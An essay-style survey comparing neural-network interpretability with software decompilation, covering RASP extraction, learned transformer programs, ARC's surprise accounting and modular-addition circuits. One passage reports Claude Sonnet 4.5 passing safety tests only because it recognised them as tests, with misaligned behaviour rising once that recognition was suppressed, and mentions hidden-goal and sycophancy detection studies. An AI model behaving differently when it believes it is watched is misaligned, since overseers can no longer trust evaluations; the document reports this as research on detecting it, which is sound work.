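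The strongest support for the alternative comes from the five formal languages where the network generalized, with 100% accuracy on the longest inputs, but decompilation failed. It failed because these networks needed real layer normalization, with a divisor that changes from input to input. One of them recognises brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the rule above gives a correct program for depth three. The depth-three network might have learned something more complicated, but it had only one layer, one head and 16 entries in its residual stream, the same size as the depth-two network.

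Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program when layer normalization can't be made linear, but they say this seems uncommon. Five failures in 14 is a lot for a method whose failures are meant to be informative. When they trained ten networks from different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, generalizing and being decompilable didn't always go together either:

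| Task | Generalized in length | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The two counts agreed for the other four tasks. Some of the networks in the last two rows may have narrowly missed the 90% accuracy needed to count as generalizing, but they still had short programs.

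A network can also follow a short program on inputs of the lengths it was trained on and do something else on longer ones. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on the longest inputs, and applied the method again, this time requiring a match only up to length 50. The method could then decompile three of them. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still left a match close to zero.

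Two further results favour the authors' interpretation. When they kept the original layer normalization and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed many connections to reproduce their behaviour, so the linearity assumption wasn't the only obstacle. One of the five languages on which decompilation failed requires the last symbol other than 2 to be a 0. Earlier theoretical work had shown that no program for this language exists in C-RASP, a closely related dialect, so the failure would be expected.

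The failures are much weaker evidence than the successes. Anyone can check an extracted program by running it and comparing it with the network, but a failed search doesn't show that no such program exists. The addition network is also a poor test, because it got only half its answers right even on lengths it had trained on. A better test would use networks trained to follow a known program, such as those in Gupta and colleagues' collection, and count how often the method fails to find that program.

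### Networks designed to be decompiled

Other researchers avoid a difficult search by changing the architecture before training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict transformers so that the trained networks convert directly into Python. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the main restrictions. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, as in Tracr, and the weights are discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads. Gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice directly, so it adjusts the probability of each option.

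The restrictions have drawbacks. *Learning Transformer Programs* reports that these networks can struggle to learn on longer inputs and don't always find simple solutions. Their attention heads must also choose a single position instead of averaging over several, and theorists have shown that this limits what a transformer can compute. The resulting programs can still be complicated and hard to follow.

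These programs can also be wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) re-examined such programs on nine tasks and found that some with perfect scores on randomly sampled tests fail on other inputs. In a task that ranks values by frequency, the program sometimes counted correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Because the conversion is exact, the networks make the same errors. Readable code made the errors easier to find but did not prevent them.

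Lai-Dang, Kang and Son's *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) changed how the network makes its discrete choices. The network starts training with soft mixtures of options and gradually moves to a method that favours a few of them. Zhang, Bi and colleagues' *Weights to Code* (2026) adopted this technique for its Discrete Transformer, which can also work with continuous quantities.

The Discrete Transformer's residual stream is a growing list of single numbers. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into a new one. Zhang and colleagues identify a head's rule by checking whether the head always reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the output, substituting each formula into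 the next.

For finding the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, the code simplified to y + ReLU(x − y), the same formula as the hand-written maximum network at the start of this comparison. When the network was retrained without MLPs, an attention head copied the larger number. For checking whether two bits differ, the recovered formula was x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The raw code was full of constants like −0.41 and 3.57, and the formula appeared only after algebraic simplification.

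Zhang and colleagues report that the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, the earlier system for recurrent networks. The programs also worked on five tasks with continuous values, such as a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. In the worst failure, on a physics task involving a magnetic field, the program was right only 2% of the time. Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, and the team left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express.

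They acknowledge that the design makes the model easier to read but limits what it can compute. A head that copies one number can't average a whole sequence at once, as the ordinary transformer did to find the most frequent letter. Combining many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer, and most of their experiments used sequences of just ten numbers. They could extract a program for a running average only by allowing ordinary soft attention again.

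### Language models

Nobody has yet decompiled a language model in this way. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text covers so much grammar and factual knowledge. They consider it more plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads in real language models support this idea, since they carry out almost the same steps as the copying program, but it still needs testing.

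The method also assumes GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most modern models have replaced. Its matrices grow with the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a single token-with-token matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and a variable that combines three tokens, like the one in the second copying network, would need about 10<sup>14</sup>.

A less ambitious approach describes one attention head at a time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, 2026) recorded where heads attended in simple children's stories, then asked a language model to write Python functions that predict the same pattern from the text alone. They did this for every head in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, for about $150. They scored each function by dividing the overlap between its predicted attention and the head's real attention by their combined total, counting the overlap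 once. If a head splits its attention 80–20 between two tokens and the function predicts 100–0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

With the best available function for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best function was one written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some functions are general enough to describe many heads. It also suggests that the language model that wrote the functions, Claude Sonnet 4, often missed what was distinctive about the head it was shown. Sonnet 4 is well behind today's best models, so newer ones might write better functions.

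They then replaced attention patterns in the running models with the functions. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by as little as 16%. Replacing the patterns of only 5–10% of the heads with functions of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%, so the patterns mattered to the models' predictions.

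But switching a head off is a fairer comparison, and for many heads it did no more harm than replacing it with the function. On question-answering tests, the two methods gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or switched off. Many of the best-matched heads are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little, so a one-line function predicts them very well without explaining much of the model.

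The functions also predict only where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what information it moves. This is like knowing which addresses a routine reads without knowing what it does with the data. The functions can call a language-processing library to analyse a sentence's grammar, but the head has only the activations from earlier layers. Even if a function matched the head's attention pattern perfectly, that would not show that the model finds the pattern in the same way.

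*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that one short function can describe a typical head. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, by operation while the model read passages from four novels. After excluding attention sinks, it found that almost every head mixed several operations, and that the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the median head's remaining attention, though the exact share depends on how finely the operations are divided. This helps explain how simple functions can score well in Hayes and colleagues' tests, which include the sinks. Outside the sinks, a faithful description of one head would probably need several functions and a rule for combining them.

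## What counts as a full or partial decompilation

Huang and colleagues counted a transformer as decompiled when a program matched its predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Other researchers use different standards, and the same explanation can meet some of them and fail others.

Matching outputs on test inputs is the easiest standard to check, but it gives little evidence about untested inputs or how the network reaches its answers. A stricter standard also requires the explanation to predict what happens when researchers change activations inside the network. Suppose an explanation claims that a neuron only records whether a bracket is open. Replacing its activation with one from any other text with an open bracket should then leave the output unchanged. A method called causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation permits and measures how much the network's performance falls. In *An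 Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Leo Gao of OpenAI reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones.

A third standard is to write a replacement from the explanation and run it. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called hand-writing a network's weights "a very high standard" of understanding. The handwritten curve detectors came close to meeting it. But a replacement can do the same job by a different method, and then its success is little evidence of how the original works.

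The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that researches AI alignment theory, defines an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of a network's performance. This means deducing the network's loss (the error that training reduced) or accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For a network that picks one of ten numbers, a very crude estimate of accuracy would be 10%. ARC judges estimates that improve on this either by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation, or by a method called surprise accounting.

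### Surprise accounting

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (ARC, 2024) explains why ARC does not require a proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had proved lower bounds on a small transformer's accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but made the proof very long, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof must allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between the network's parts, even accidental interactions. ARC considers this unrealistic for large networks.

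ARC instead lets an estimate assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a relation. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but 1/10 is the sensible guess. To measure how much an explanation has explained, ARC adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both quantities are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so calling a fair coin toss correctly has a surprise of one bit. The first quantity counts the coincidences an explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

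ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit's two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
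| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as unpredictable as a coin toss and carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing about the gate reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates consists of 15 further coincidences, which make the halves tend to disagree and raise the chance of TRUE to about 78%. The last seven coincidences show that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

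ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its exact opposite, so nobody should expect to find a better explanation. For a trained network, ARC calls the understanding full if the total is no larger than the amount of optimisation that selected the network's weights, also measured in bits.

The shortest program that behaves like this circuit is `return true`. It would pass every behavioural test, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates always output TRUE. ARC made this distinction in reply to a reader who compared surprise accounting with choosing the shortest description of data. A lookup table can be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

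The totals depend on prior assumptions. Noticing the OR adds one bit only if AND and OR are the only options and equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would add four bits. ARC concedes that its choice is somewhat arbitrary and that it has not solved the problem.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not managed this for a model with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

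ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update a vector of hidden neurons h:

h<sub>t+1</sub> = ReLU(A h<sub>t</sub> + b x<sub>t</sub>)

A and b are weights that stay the same at every step. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

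The simplest case has two numbers, x₀ and x₁, two hidden neurons and ten weights. ARC handwrote a version that is always right. Its neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and each position's score is one neuron minus the other. For 5 followed by 2, the neurons hold 0 and 3, the scores are −3 and 3, and the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained version gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. ARC calculated the error rate from that mismatch with a few operations, whereas measuring it as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands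 of runs.

The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits of surprise, the four comparisons for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about this much optimisation, so it calls the understanding full. But ARC hasn't measured that amount separately, so even this verdict involves some judgement.

The number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This made the method roughly as efficient as sampling.

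The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for variables instead. It found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero. With the list 3, 9, 5, they would behave approximately like this:

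| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

ARC worked out three more neurons in the same way. Two track the largest number so far with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because the smallest of them is the second-largest number. In the list above, leaving out the 9 gives 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC then used all ten leave-one-out maxima in a handwritten network that is right 99% of the time.

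This is at most a partial decompilation. The handwritten network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC has not matched most of the trained network's 16 to them. ARC has described the first five of those 16 only approximately, with errors that grow as the neurons get more complicated, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC also can't yet use what it knows to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well. It has challenged others to find a method that does this as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation, and says success would be a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk given in August, still presented models of this size as uninterpreted.

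Sampling is hard to beat here, because 10,000 random lists are enough to estimate the accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. It works much less well for rare failures, since a million samples would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, while a good explanation might reveal it. In the logic circuit, someone who had tested only some of the inputs could discover the 23 coincidences and deduce the output for the rest.

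However, a method could produce good estimates without helping anyone understand the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling by calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs. The networks have random weights, so they contain no learned algorithm to decompile. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Its standard is most useful for checking whether a readable explanation has left something out.

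### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

Few software analysts would try to meet a standard this strict. Yona told Nanda in 2022 that fully reversing a program is "a massive waste of time". Analysts with a narrower question may still need to get one detail exactly right, such as whether a function reads a short or a long integer, because details like this can cause security flaws.

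Three years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar choice about networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and larger ones revealed new concepts in what smaller ones had missed. Networks also "self-repair": when researchers remove one component, others compensate, which hides what the removed component did. Today's models reason at length and use tools, so much of what matters spans many forward passes. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading models.

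Partial understanding has proved useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but only because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector could have contained something that caused bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

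The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and resemble a problem it expects in future models. In one, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others had to find it. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead, since a lie detector might score perfectly by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measurement.

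Google DeepMind suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability has succeeded mostly on the clear part. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation of "her" in the princess sentence fits this view, because its six pieces were neat but left out much of what the model used.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In a post published a few days after Google DeepMind's, Gao argues for still aiming at full understanding. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like software that someone fixed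 by toggling settings until the error disappeared.

Gao thinks progress can be measured even without an exact definition of full understanding. The circuit that researchers described in 2022 for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. As Gao partly admits, this comparison favours the newer work because those transformers, unlike GPT-2, were trained to be readable. Gao next aims for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

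One commenter replied that no person could hold every detail of such a model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. If good but uncertain arguments are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious.

Much of the disagreement depends on which questions people want to answer. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to understand the rest of Sonnet 4.5 to test whether subtracting a vector changed its behaviour. But they couldn't conclude from the result that the model had no other way of recognising a test, because that is a claim about the whole network. The case for Gao's goal is strongest for such claims, but no existing method can establish them for a large model.

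### What makes an operating system understandable

Whether Olah's comparison with operating systems is reassuring depends on how people understand such large programs. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* cites an experiment in which analysts needed an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about fragments of decompiled code, each under 150 lines. At that rate, one analyst would need more than two working years to get through a million lines, and large operating systems have tens of millions.

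People manage because they can divide the work, so no one has to understand everything at once. Someone studying how an operating system stores files can mostly ignore how it controls a printer. The parts communicate through defined interfaces, and the processor stops ordinary programs from overwriting one another's memory. Analysts also have the automatic tools that Magin credits with making modern reverse engineering feasible.

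If most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata reports, a network's memory is at least partly divided into variables, like a program's. Olah argues that this would provide the "ultimate kind of modularity", because a reader could consider each weight separately as a link between two known features. But nothing in a transformer enforces this separation. All its layers share the residual stream, and many weak links can together have more effect than the few that a reader has noticed.

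The 432-parameter network shows that size isn't the only obstacle. Its weights would fit on one page, and a programmer could write a correct program for the task in a few lines. The comparison with the 39-minute fragments isn't quite fair, because those analysts only had to answer set questions, and ARC can already answer some questions about its network. But ordinary code can often meet ARC's stricter standard too. A reader of the invoice loop can deduce that it gives the right total unless the sum exceeds what a 32-bit integer can hold, about $21 million when counted in cents. There is no such simple condition for the trained network, because its calculations are only approximately right and its errors come from many small mismatches.

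### Whether AI systems can do the reading

If the main obstacle is labour, AI systems could remove much of it. Basque and colleagues note that software analysts have already added language models to standard tools such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra. For networks, AI systems can easily write descriptions of neurons and attention heads, so checking explanations is now a larger share of the work. Hayes and colleagues' functions show that a description can score well and still explain little.

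In Ahmed's tests of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 often misidentified image classifiers from their weights alone, but some of its deductions were impressive. It correctly worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three updates, using statistics stored with the weights. It also noticed that the weights for red, green and blue had stayed unusually close together in a network trained on Japanese characters, and concluded that the pictures were grey. It then wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 80–85% confidence.

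The model reported that it had read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. This made some of its conclusions unreliable. In one session on cats and dogs, it examined 10 of 78 hidden units, found that evidence for the class was strongest at the top of the image, and inferred that this reflected heads and ears. Across all 78 units, however, the evidence was strongest in the second row. Ahmed concludes that the model combined accurate local arithmetic with guesses based on well-known datasets. But following 125,000 weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader, and Ahmed did not test whether the model could calculate the network's output for a given image.

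Other systems do better with more help. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights while ordinary code does part of the calculation. They simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. That meets the standard of matching behaviour, but anyone with the weights can already get the same outputs by running the network.

According to Ahmed's summary of a report by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights. Ahmed cautions that a better score doesn't prove GPT-6 Astra understood the network, because it may have searched until it found an edit that helped. In another test, GPT-6 Astra could identify which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with its user) when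 it was able to inspect their attention patterns, but not from the weights alone.

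## Whether there is one algorithm to recover when no source was written

One objection to the analogy is that decompiling recovers a program's source code, but a trained network never had any, so an interpretability researcher has nothing to recover.

The second step is true in the ordinary sense of "source code", although some researchers say the training data play that role. The first step is wrong. As the invoice function showed, a decompiler returns an equivalent program, not the original text, so the original doesn't have to exist. Programmers sometimes write machine instructions by hand. If someone had written the eight instructions of the invoice loop that way, the decompiler would have produced the same C code.

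The decompiler has only the bytes to work from. Together with the processor manual, those bytes determine what the program does at each step, whatever its author was thinking. A defender of the argument could reply that the person typing still had an algorithm in mind, while nobody did for a network's weights. That difference doesn't matter if the weights also determine a single algorithm.

### Adding numbers by rotating around a circle

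The best-studied test is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeded 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it had learned a very different method:

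1. The embedding places each number a on a circle at angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles using standard trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The final layers give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

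On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°. The answer 1 is also at 30°, so it scores cos(0°) = 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores low on the others.

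Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five circles from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers recovered an algorithm that nobody had written, so the conclusion of the no-source argument is false for at least one network.

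### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method, which they call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, these pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
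|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 8 and 5 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this by roughly doubling the direction, since 30° and 390° both point to 1. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, which attention does well.

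The Pizza can't use a single circle to distinguish the sums of opposite pairs, because their midpoints are all at the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints very close to the centre. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

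This weakness also lets researchers tell the methods apart. On a single circle, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much the right answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, and divided this by how much it varies among all pairs. They call this ratio distance irrelevance, and it was 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network.

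A second measurement compares how the score responds to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its score should respond to both in the same way. The responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network.

Both networks give the right answer for every pair, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, and below a certain point training produced Pizzas instead of Clocks. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained stored the numbers in clean circles, and they left the other networks' methods for later work.

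### One algorithm or two

Other researchers think the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, base their case on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers and only 10 is in both sets.

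A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller divisors like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to numbers near one another on that circle. They found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. They accept that the circuits can compute their features very differently, and compare this to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists in different ways.

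In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits. They go further, arguing that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways. If they are right, the two architectures don't produce different circuits in the way Zhong and colleagues thought.

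The first of these claims doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Merge sort and quicksort have different steps, but they count as the same algorithm if the description says only that a program sorts by repeatedly dividing a list. A decompiler avoids this ambiguity because it writes its output in C, which requires a certain level of detail. Interpretability researchers have no shared language for their descriptions, so they can agree on every activation and still differ on whether there are one or two algorithms. Huang and colleagues' method has a fixed output language, and it gave the same three-line program for networks with seven different circuits.

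### Many explanations of one small network

Even when researchers agree on the level of detail, more than one explanation may pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute logic functions and searched for every explanation that passed the field's usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

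Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. The first looks for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then assigns a logic gate to each neuron. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers replace a neuron's value with its value from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

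An even smaller network shows how this can happen. It has three hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(1 − a − b). Its output is

0.75 + 0.25 × first neuron − 1.25 × second − 0.75 × third

and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output | Output without the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
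| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The network gives the right answers with or without the first neuron, so it contains two working circuits. The first neuron can also be interpreted as computing either OR, if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", or AND, if only values above 1.5 do. Both interpretations pass the swapping test, because swapping two values that count as the same never moves the output across 0.5.

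But the first neuron holds the sum of the inputs. The two interpretations conflict only because the rules require it to be described as a logic gate, and a language with numbers would have given one natural description. Some of the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found may exist for the same reason. Many of the 85 circuits may also be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism. A circuit that works alone, like the six-piece explanation of "her", may leave out much of what the network uses.

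Still, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less of the network unused. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to make one edit, but not for someone trying to find out whether the network computes a particular intermediate value, because two accepted explanations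 can disagree on whether it does.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In Méloux and colleagues' tests, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often first map a layer's activations to new coordinates. They then replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert the result back into activations and run the remaining layers. If the output changes the way the algorithm's output would, they count the coordinate as one of the algorithm's variables. The map is usually a rotation or something similar, but the formal definition doesn't require this.

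Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every possible output can be reached from every layer by choosing suitable activations.
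- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

In the proof, no two inputs produce the same activations at a layer, so the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute any value the algorithm would have computed from it. The new coordinates can therefore hold the algorithm's variables even if the network never computes them.

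The second step deals with the swaps, which create combinations of coordinates that the network never produces on its own. The map must convert each combination back into activations, and it can choose any unused ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and uses the network to display the answer. There are always enough activations to choose from, because the swaps are countable and the suitable activations are uncountable.

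Sutter and colleagues also showed that a map like this can be learned in practice. They used the "Mary and John" task and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match was essentially perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. The success of a linear map, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

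Philosophers had the same worry about physical objects. In the 1980s Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, because one can label the states it passes through as the automaton's states. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that didn't occur, such as receiving different inputs. Kolen's objection to extracting automata resembles Putnam's argument. Swapping activations tests the kind of alternative situation Chalmers had in mind, but Sutter and colleagues' maps pass that test too, so there must also be a limit on how one labels the states.

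### Limiting the map

The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps. Researchers can still find the circles in modular addition this way, because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains a circle. But this limit assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they store some information in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so the maps themselves may have computed part of the algorithm.

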